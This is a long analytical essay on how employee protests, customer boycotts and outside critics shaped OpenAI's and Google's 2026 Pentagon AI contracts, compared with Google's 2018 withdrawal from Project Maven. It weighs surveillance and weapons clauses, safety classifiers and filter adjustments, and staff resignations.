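Altman contacted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, the day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum. Within 24 hours they had a framework in which OpenAI accepted "all lawful use" of its models, the phrase Anthropic was resisting, according to a New York Times account cited in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. On the Friday night, Altman wrote on X that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on mass surveillance and the use of force, and that "we put them into our agreement", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026).

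On Saturday OpenAI published a few of the contract's clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Outside readers doubted that the clauses would hold, and Altman spent the evening answering questions on X. By Monday morning activists had chalked "Where are your redlines?" and other messages on the pavement outside the company's San Francisco office. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, posted, "i personally don't think this deal was worth it". Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that the post drew nearly 500,000 views.

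Altman wrote to the staff that day and later shared the message on X. He admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to get the deal out on Friday. He wrote that the company had been trying to calm the dispute between the government and the labs, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also announced the new wording. Mills reported that Altman had gone back to Michael to rework the contract.

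Staff views on the deal varied. An anonymous employee told Gold, in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. Many also accepted that OpenAI should support the government while the US competes with China, but objected to the haste of the deal and to how the company had explained itself. Some were annoyed that outsiders treated Anthropic as heroic after its years of work with the Pentagon and with Palantir, a defence contractor. This is one person's account of a staff of thousands, and nobody has published a count of the deal's opponents.

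The argument continued after the rewording. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyse the new wording. According to Nolan, OpenAI staff also called for outside lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. This was sensible, because definitions and exceptions elsewhere in a contract can weaken a clause that looks strong by itself. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had promised a fuller explanation of the terms. On Tuesday she told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you," according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). OpenAI has not published the full contract, and no review by lawyers acting for the staff has become public.

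### What the new wording changed

The table compares the clauses that OpenAI published on 28 February with the additions of 2 March.

| | Published 28 February | Announced 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Watching Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | No intentional use "for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Data bought from companies | No mention | Ban includes use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
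| Intelligence agencies | Rules for "intelligence activities", with no agency excluded | Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA will not use the services |
| Permitted uses | "all lawful purposes" | No change |
| Autonomous weapons | Model may not direct them independently where law or policy "requires human control" | No change |

The addition about purchased data is probably the most valuable. Data brokers buy records of people's movements, web browsing and finances from apps and other companies, and resell them. Mills points out that the old clause named only "private information", which would have allowed analysis of such purchases. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that the government can legally buy this data. He said that letting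 AI analyse huge amounts of it could, in effect, become mass surveillance, and that no law prohibits this.

The Pentagon already buys such data. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had paid for access to Americans' phone locations without a warrant, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved the purchase. But Mulligan told an X user that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept called this false, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the practice.

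The ban on surveillance also became broader. The old clause applied only to "unconstrained" monitoring, and nearly every official programme has some constraint, such as a stated purpose or a supervisor's approval. It also deferred to a list of existing laws and orders. Laperruque (2026) notes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one of those laws, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The new clause covers intentional domestic surveillance, whether or not it is constrained. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the change "a significant improvement" on surveillance.

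OpenAI's gain on intelligence agencies is less clear. Mulligan said the agreement excluded the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, along with the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agency that analyses satellite images. But over the weekend, before the change, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had posted an assurance from Mulligan that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most of what the NSA does. Nolan pointed out that the Defense Intelligence Agency also works under Title 10, the law for the armed forces, so a ban on Title 50 work would not automatically stop it from using the model for Title 10 work. Excluding whole agencies rules out both uses, so the announcement added something even if Mulligan's earlier assurance was accurate.

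But OpenAI published no clause containing the exclusion. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work, such as work for the war against Iran. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. Laperruque asks whether an excluded agency could have another part of the Pentagon run its searches, or use the model through a joint task force. Jack Poulson, who writes a newsletter on military technology, has reported on a separate OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, which conducts operations in computer networks. According to Altman, a "follow-on modification" would be enough to give the NSA access. OpenAI and the Pentagon could negotiate one without telling the public or most of OpenAI's staff.

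### An analyst with purchased location data

Suppose an analyst at a military command has a file of phone locations that the Pentagon bought from a broker. It covers 10 million phones around the world, and 1% of them, or 100,000, belong to Americans. Real purchases can be larger. Laperruque describes US Special Operations Command's purchase of data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculates that if 1% of those users were American, the military would have acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans.

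An analyst might ask OpenAI's model to find every phone that visited a foreign weapons depot and trace where each has been since. If thirty of the phones belonged to Americans, the results would show where those people live and work. The Pentagon could argue that the analyst was looking for foreigners and that the Americans' data came up incidentally. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) warns that unless the contract addresses foreseeable by-products, the word "intentionally" "may swallow the prohibition". The old clause would not have stopped this search either, so the protest did not improve the contract on this point.

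Now suppose the analyst asks which phones were at a protest in Chicago and where their owners live. Under the old wording, the Pentagon could have said that purchased data was not private and that an approved search was not unconstrained. OpenAI's best objection would have relied on a separate clause on domestic law enforcement, which might not apply to a military threat assessment. Under the new wording, OpenAI could object that the analyst was deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data, which is almost exactly what the clause describes.

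The Pentagon might reply that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. According to Laperruque, the government has long used this argument to defend searches of material gathered under FISA. "Tracking" and "monitoring" have no published definition, and a lawyer could argue that both involve watching someone over time, which a single search does not. But the clause mentions the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement, which would be odd if only collection counted.

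The clause's opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", gives the Pentagon a better argument. If the phrase limits the ban, the clause forbids only surveillance that is already illegal, and the Pentagon's lawyers think that buying and searching location data is legal. The phrase could instead mean only that the ban is consistent with the law, in which case the clause forbids the protest search even where the law allows it. Tillipman, an expert in procurement law, favours the first reading because OpenAI's agreement defines its other limits by rules that the government interprets. OpenAI could answer that the first reading would leave the express mention of purchased data with almost no effect.

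A court could accept either argument, and it would have little precedent to guide it. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that electronic location tracking required a warrant. The executive branch has never published why it thinks buying the same kind of data is constitutional, Laperruque writes, and no independent court has ruled on the question. Because of the rewording, OpenAI might now win an objection to the protest search that would have been very weak under the original wording.

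### What stayed the same

The Pentagon may still use the models "for all lawful purposes". A State Department official publicly said the same, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI therefore accepted the any-lawful-use clause that Anthropic had refused, and added its limits to it.

The additions of 2 March did not mention autonomous weapons. The contract's existing clause bars the model from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could drop that requirement for some kind of weapon, and the contractual limit might then no longer apply. The cross-company letter had opposed both of the uses Anthropic forbade, but its signatories got no new limits on weapons.

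OpenAI responded to the worry about changing rules by saying that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text gives this little support. The only rule in it with a date is a January 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, cited in a sentence about testing. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues from 150 years of Supreme Court decisions that "lawful purposes" means whatever the law permits when the customer uses the system. Jain also saw nothing in the published clauses to prevent later changes in policy. An unpublished clause might still prove OpenAI right. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clear up the doubts.

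### Who could stop a forbidden use?

If the analyst ran the protest search anyway, OpenAI would have to find out and then persuade the Pentagon that the search broke the contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, Tillipman explains, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. Prototype deals often use an "other transaction" agreement instead, which falls outside the usual procurement rules and gives the supplier only the remedies it has negotiated. OpenAI did not say which type it had used. Poulson counts its original Pentagon award as an other transaction agreement, and records released since then show the classified deployment as an amendment to that award, so OpenAI probably has only the remedies it negotiated.

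OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. But by then the search would have happened, and the government might not let OpenAI leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. The government had also just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing its terms.

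OpenAI's argument relies more on engineering than on law. Its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI controls what it calls its safety stack, which includes programs called classifiers that check how people are using the model. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the users, and safety researchers are also involved. The company says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

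These controls are the best part of OpenAI's argument, because a classifier could block the protest search before it ran, and a lawsuit could not. Tillipman thinks they may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. In an academic paper, Tillipman (2026) adds that they might restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the express prohibitions Anthropic sought. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those prohibitions.

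But it is not clear that OpenAI may block a lawful request, because the published clauses do not settle whether the safety stack or the any-lawful-use clause takes priority. In January, Hegseth had told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told staff on 3 March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that OpenAI would have the best models and that the government would therefore work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On his account, the protection depends on OpenAI staying far enough ahead of its rivals that the Pentagon will accept the safety stack.

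Keeping a model in the cloud also limits its use in weapons less than OpenAI implies. The restriction makes it hard to build the model into a drone that chooses its own targets, but a model in a data centre can still propose targets for people to approve, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign. Laperruque warns that such approval may be a formality and cites Lavender, an Israeli system whose users spent less than a minute reviewing each target.

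OpenAI's cleared staff may matter more than its cloud deployment. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described a contract document dated 27 February under which OpenAI places engineers with the military, including at combatant commands. Their stated job is to help government employees set up and use the system, not to police it. The document also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. None of the released papers on Google's and xAI's deals has such a section, so OpenAI may have won something its rivals lack. The embedded engineers would be the employees most likely to notice a forbidden use, but secrecy rules would make it very hard for them to protest publicly.

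### Is the new wording in force?

When Mills reported the additions on the night of 2 March, the two sides had agreed on them but not formally signed them. OpenAI's post presents them as part of the agreement. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published a signed version, and the contract document dated 27 February predates the additions.

In September the OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that "our signed agreement" ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, the three red lines OpenAI had announced on 28 February. He did not mention purchased data or the exclusion of intelligence agencies. The 2 March wording probably applies, since OpenAI announced it as agreed and neither side is known to have withdrawn it, but the public record doesn't prove that anyone signed it.

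The Intercept had obtained the 27 February document through a freedom of information lawsuit, and the same records contained a phrase that seemed to contradict OpenAI's promises. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI was required to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The phrase comes from P00003, an amendment to the July 2025 prototype deal, not from the 27 February agreement on classified networks. OpenAI and the government appeared to accept an expanded version of that amendment in a separate document signed on 6 February.

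OpenAI says the phrase was in a draft, and that it rejected the language and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also says the phrase is not in any of its active contracts with the company. Their account has some problems. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of the lawyer's reversals is specific, and neither side has produced the final text.

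The phrase matters because OpenAI relies on technical controls to enforce its limits. In February it wrote that it was not providing "guardrails off" models. A model trained to refuse rarely would lack one layer of protection, but it could still have separate classifiers around it, so the phrase alone would not prove that statement false. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government has redacted all of the section's text. The staff who protested in March could argue only about the clauses OpenAI had chosen to publish, so the request for independent lawyers went further than any demand about surveillance.

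### Why Altman changed the contract

Altman changed the contract after staff objected, partly in the direction they wanted. But customers, lawyers and journalists also complained during the same three days. Tillipman attributes the amendment to public backlash, citing the cross-company letter and a user boycott, and finds no formal legal review that prompted it.

The best sign that the staff mattered is that Altman wrote his explanation for them, then shared it publicly. He held an all-staff meeting the next day and again called the rush a mistake. But chief executives often brief employees first, and Altman had already spent Saturday evening replying to strangers.

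Customers could cost OpenAI money more directly than staff could. The Standard's *OpenAI to amend Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards following 700000 boycotts* repeats a report that some 700,000 users cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US App Store. At $20 a month, those subscriptions would bring in $168 million a year, while the Pentagon deal of July 2025 was worth at most $200 million over two years. If the reported number is right and the customers stayed away, the boycott could have cost OpenAI more than that deal would earn. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for staff, and no group of employees is known to have threatened to resign.

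Outside critics seem to have influenced the drafting most. Jain and others had identified purchased data as the gap in the old clause, and the new clause explicitly mentions it. Brown, the researcher, backed the revised terms and said the original left too many open questions about AI-enabled surveillance. He also said he would become more involved in OpenAI's policy work because researchers should have a voice in such decisions.

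The Pentagon made it easy for OpenAI to change the contract. An official told Mills that the added language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", which implies that the department gave up nothing it wanted. OpenAI kept the contract and lost little by asking for the change, so B − b in the earlier inequality was close to zero and even modest pressure was enough.

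The Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to what it had denied Anthropic. According to The Atlantic, as cited by Nolan, Anthropic had sought similar guarantees about purchased data, and they were a major reason its talks collapsed. One explanation for the change is that the Pentagon had just excluded a supplier its commanders relied on and could not risk losing another. Tillipman's explanation is that OpenAI's wording lets the government interpret the limits, whereas Anthropic wanted to enforce them itself. Both are probably true, and if Tillipman is right, the staff won the concession partly because it was weak.

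By OpenAI's account of the February draft, the company rejected "minimal refusal rates". If so, its executives resisted the Pentagon over wording before any staff protest, and might eventually have improved the surveillance clause without one. But they signed on 27 February without that improvement, and asked for more only after the criticism. The staff deserve part of the credit for the rewording, though the evidence doesn't show whether customers and critics would have obtained it without them.

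### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski announced on 7 March that she had resigned from OpenAI over the deal, according to *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (Brettell, 2026). Her departure can't have caused the new wording, because Altman had announced it five days earlier. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) adds that she saw a role for AI in national security and expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team".

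The rewording could not have fully met her complaint, because it came after the rush she objected to and did not change the weapons clause. OpenAI responded by repeating that its red lines were "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", a simpler and stronger promise than the one in the published clauses. OpenAI is not known to have changed those clauses again after she left.

Kalinowski had joined from Meta in November 2024. On a typical four-year vesting schedule, she would have given up about two thirds of her first grant, though her actual terms are not public. Early reports called her the head of robotics. OpenAI corrected them in a statement printed in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), saying she had handled hardware and operations within the robotics division and was not a researcher. The company had an interest in making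 its loss look small, but the distinction matters for her leverage because the Pentagon was buying language models, which OpenAI could deliver without her.

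## Why Google dropped a Pentagon contract in 2018 and kept one in 2026

Google's staff won much more in 2018 than OpenAI's staff did in 2026. After a protest in 2018, Google gave up a Pentagon contract and promised not to build weapons. But in April 2026, Google signed a far broader Pentagon contract on the same day more than 600 employees asked it to refuse.

### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out objects in drone video, which helps the military find targets. Google worked on it under a contract worth a few million dollars. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed an internal petition against the work and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

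In April 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting that the company was drafting ethical principles for its technology. Fortune (2018), citing the news site Defense One, reported that she was sorry Google had signed the contract without such principles and promised not to take on similar work until they existed. In June Google decided not to renew the contract, which expired in March 2019. Palantir took over the work.

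Google published its AI principles that same June. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", it ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Alex Turner, a research scientist who left over the 2026 contract, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the principles led Google to drop its bid for another Pentagon contract, worth $10 billion, later in 2018. Google said at the time that it also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required.

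The staff deserve most of the credit for the Maven decision. After they protested, Google did what they had asked, even though the Pentagon wanted the work to continue. Pentagon officials still blamed the employees eight years later, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. The protest had much less effect on the Pentagon, which continued the programme without Google. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the military has since used Maven to select targets in the conflict with Iran.

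### Google's return to defence work

Google began to rebuild its defence business within a few years. In 2021 it wanted to compete for the Pentagon's next large cloud project, as Carpenter (2021) reported in *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts*. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each won a share of that project, which was worth up to $9 billion in total. The principles still ruled out weapons, but not selling computing services to the armed forces.

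On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Google would now weigh each project's benefits against its harms. This rule can adapt to uses nobody foresaw in 2018, but Turner objects that nobody can violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it". Employees who opposed a weapons project could no longer point to a published promise, as they could from 2018 to 2025, and had to argue against each project separately.

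By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini chatbot was running on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. In March 2026, Google made Gemini agents available to the Pentagon's three million personnel for unclassified tasks, such as summarising meetings.

Google did withdraw from one military project that winter, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It left on 11 February, after advancing in the contest. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026), though the company officially blamed a lack of resources, The Next Web reported. The staff campaign that spring can't have caused the withdrawal, which came first. The withdrawal does suggest that Google would still refuse work that was obviously about weapons, but that is hard to judge for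 a general-purpose model on a classified network.

### A campaign aimed at one executive

Turner worked on AI safety at DeepMind and spent two months trying to prevent the 2026 contract. He assumed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because a few hard-to-replace people drive the work. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-lead of Gemini, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

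About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed a petition to Dean in a day or two. Turner also persuaded Dean to sign the court brief supporting Anthropic. In March he met Dean for lunch, bringing a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body that Dean would lead. If executives overruled that body, a yearly report to AI staff would have to disclose it. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred it to senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment. Other senior managers told him not to worry, because Google's leaders would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

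Turner relied on one person because he thought that if several senior people threatened to leave together, Google could offer some of them $15 million each to stay, and the rest would no longer know who was still committed. Relying on one person avoids that problem, but the plan fails if that person won't make the threat. Turner doesn't think Dean made it, though he is inferring this from the terms Google accepted.

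The campaign may have made the Pentagon slower to sign. The New York Times reported in March that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven and they worried it might back out again, and that the court brief had added to their concerns. Google signed about six weeks later, so any delay was short.

### The letter and the deal

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees urged the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The organisers said Google had proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they considered those limits unenforceable. A classified network is cut off from the internet, so Google could not see how anyone on it was using Gemini.

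The April letter demanded a ban on all classified contracts. This went further than the cross-company letter in February, whose signatories wanted limits on two uses. Turner thought the ban was the wrong limit, but he signed the April letter because he preferred a ban to no limit.

Google signed the Pentagon contract at 4 p.m. the same day, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The letter had probably come too late to affect the terms, but management had known for two months that many researchers objected.

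Google did not announce the deal to its staff, according to Turner, who learned of it late that night from a group chat. On the Tuesday, Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, sent employees a memo that defended military work without confirming that the contract existed (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026). He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments". He argued that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technology (The Verge Today, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026).

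Turner called the deal "shameful" on X. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there and wondered how he was supposed to do his job that day. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

### What Google agreed to

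Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the contract. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from The Information, which relied on a person familiar with the matter. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a separate source who confirmed the "all lawful use" condition. Google describes the deal as an amendment to an existing contract.

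The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The contract also states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow: mass surveillance inside the US, and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told reporters that "should not" makes such uses unwelcome but not a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, said "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to step in between the choice of a target and the order to fire.

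Google also has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust Gemini's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Suppose a military analyst asks Gemini to use purchased location data to identify people who attended a protest, and a filter blocks the request. The Pentagon could ask Google to change the filter. If Google cited the sentence about mass surveillance, the Pentagon could reply that the sentence creates no duty and that Pentagon lawyers consider the search legal. On Bullock's reading, Google would then have to stop the filter from blocking the request. Google could still use the sentence in a public argument, if the company ever learned of the request.

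OpenAI also accepted all lawful uses, but it obtained a clause against intentional domestic surveillance and says it keeps full discretion over its safety controls. Bullock found no comparable guarantee on surveillance in Google's terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract could narrow the difference.

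### How the two years compare

| Factor | 2018 | 2026 | Evidence that it affected the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who signed | About 4,000 (4.7%) | About 600, later 1,000 (0.3% to 0.5%) | The fall is clear, its effect is an inference |
| Direct value of the contract | A few million dollars | Reportedly up to $200 million | Weak, since both sums are tiny for Google |
| Rival suppliers | Palantir took over afterwards | OpenAI and xAI had already signed | Google's own statements point to other suppliers |
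| Government retaliation | No known threat | Anthropic already punished | Threat documented, Google's reasoning unknown |
| Internal forums | Lists and a social network open to staff | Many of them closed | Participants' accounts |
| Layoffs | Not a major concern | Job cuts across the industry | Participants' opinion |
| Secrecy | Months of open argument before the decision | No internal announcement | Staff accounts, plus a memo that avoided the subject |

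The percentages use the headcount of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which was about 85,000 in spring 2018 and is now nearly 200,000. By this measure, participation fell by about 90%. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2026 campaign, because the 2018 petition had weeks to collect names and the figure of 600 dates from the day Google signed. A third of the 2026 signatories asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation, and others may not have signed for the same reason. But about 800 Google employees had signed the February letter, so two campaigns with different demands drew roughly the same number of supporters.

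DeepMind's share was probably higher, though nobody has published a breakdown. In 2024, 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter against military contracts. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* put them at about 5% of the lab's staff, which implies a total of about 4,000. If DeepMind was still that size, at most about 6% of its staff signed Turner's petition, which had 250 signatures, and at most a quarter signed the April letter, which had 1,000.

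Military revenue explains less of the difference than it seems to, because Google still barely depends on it. The Next Web (2026) attributes the success of the 2018 protest to that lack of dependence, but deals like the 2026 one are worth only up to $200 million each, according to Reuters figures in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. Future contracts mattered more, but they were also at stake in 2018, when a senior defence official described Maven as a "pathfinder" for further work. The larger change is that Google now has an existing defence business, supplying cloud services and chatbots, which a refusal in 2026 could have damaged. In 2018 it gave up mostly the prospect of future work.

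By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the government's terms. In the game between two labs, staff need to cause much more trouble once a rival has accepted. Google's employees therefore faced a harder task in April than they would have in February, before OpenAI signed. A spokesperson said Google was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of suppliers, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, Tom's Hardware reported. Both statements suggest the Pentagon would have managed without Google.

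The government's punishment of Anthropic gave Google another reason to sign. In March, Turner had warned senior colleagues in a memo that Google would probably give in, citing its government contracts and exposure to antitrust cases. Google did sign, and a prediction made beforehand is stronger evidence than an explanation offered afterwards. But no public record shows why Pichai signed. Google had also dropped its pledge on weapons a year before the government threatened Anthropic, so its leaders were already open to this kind of work. Fear of punishment may have influenced the terms they accepted more than their decision to seek a deal.

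Google's retreat in 2018 probably made it harder to retreat again. If Pentagon officials already suspected that the company would abandon them when its staff complained, giving way to a second petition would have confirmed that suspicion. This is an inference, but it fits what those officials told the New York Times.

Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Turner's account partly supports this. He understood that Google frowned on organising through large channels, so he privately contacted people who had reacted to his posts with a heart. He still collected 250 names within about two days. The restrictions made it harder to reach people who were not already interested, which may have mattered more across Google than inside DeepMind.

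Laura Nolan also blamed layoffs for weakening staff, and an anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed that automation and smaller workforces had made it harder to push back. This is plausible for ordinary software engineers but less convincing for DeepMind's leading researchers, since rival labs were hiring them that spring and summer.

Secrecy limited the protest. The anonymous researcher said many employees did not know about the deal, and some had not heard of the letter because nobody discussed it internally. The 2018 protest had also concerned a contract already in progress, which Google could simply let expire. In 2026 staff were trying to stop Google from signing a deal, and they did not know when it would sign.

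The work changed too. Maven required Google's help with a particular military task, which engineers could refuse. Under the 2026 deal, the Pentagon gets access to Gemini through a software interface, so almost everyone who improves Gemini contributes to what the Pentagon uses. Google might need specific engineers to handle requests to adjust the filters, but few people would know about those requests.

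### After the contract

Since April, at least four people have publicly linked their resignations to Google's military work. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, announced his departure in June. The headline of Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, quotes him. Turner left the same month without another job, having declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Kirsch resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate and that the company seemed to have little idea how the Pentagon was using its AI, according to 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*.

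Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned later in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped working the day after news of the April deal, using sick leave and holiday. Her job was to make electricity grids more efficient, so her absence did not delay any military project. No group at Google is publicly known to have refused work on the contract, but DeepMind staff in London began a campaign for union recognition in May.

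Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC also spoke to other DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to. Even so, fewer people are known to have resigned than the 12 or more who left over Maven, although Google now has more than twice as many employees.

Dean, whose departure Turner had thought could stop the deal, left in August to found a start-up with three other senior Google researchers, although Pichai had tried to keep him. Turner welcomed Dean's decision but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon. According to employees cited in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), other colleagues were leaving that summer because of aggressive poaching, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to get shares in rival labs before they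 went public. Google tried to keep staff, offering some of them large retention bonuses, but few of those leaving were asking for a different contract.

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has announced a change to the contract since April. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In August Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Walker, who defended the military work in his April memo, runs that division.

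Staff did win a concession on a different subject, employment contracts. Liguori told the BBC that hers in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. DeepMind employees then protested against the clause, warning that it could silence people with safety concerns. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Google said in November it would ease the terms for new hires. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits Liguori with helping to force the change. The timing supports that, and the protest by her former colleagues probably helped. Google could give way without losing a customer, as OpenAI could over its exit agreements in 2024.

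## Staff influence on lobbying and regulation

Staff should find arguments about lobbying easier to win than the Pentagon disputes, because a lab can change its position on a law without risking a contract with a powerful customer. In 2026 OpenAI's president stopped funding a political group that many employees disliked, and the company began to support state laws of a kind it had resisted. Employees claim some of the credit for both changes.

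### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates. It formed in 2025 to help elect candidates friendly to the AI industry. Yildirim reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (2026) that it campaigned against people who wanted stricter AI laws or limits on data centres. One of them, the New York assemblymember Alex Bores, lost a congressional primary. The group said Greg Brockman and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026.

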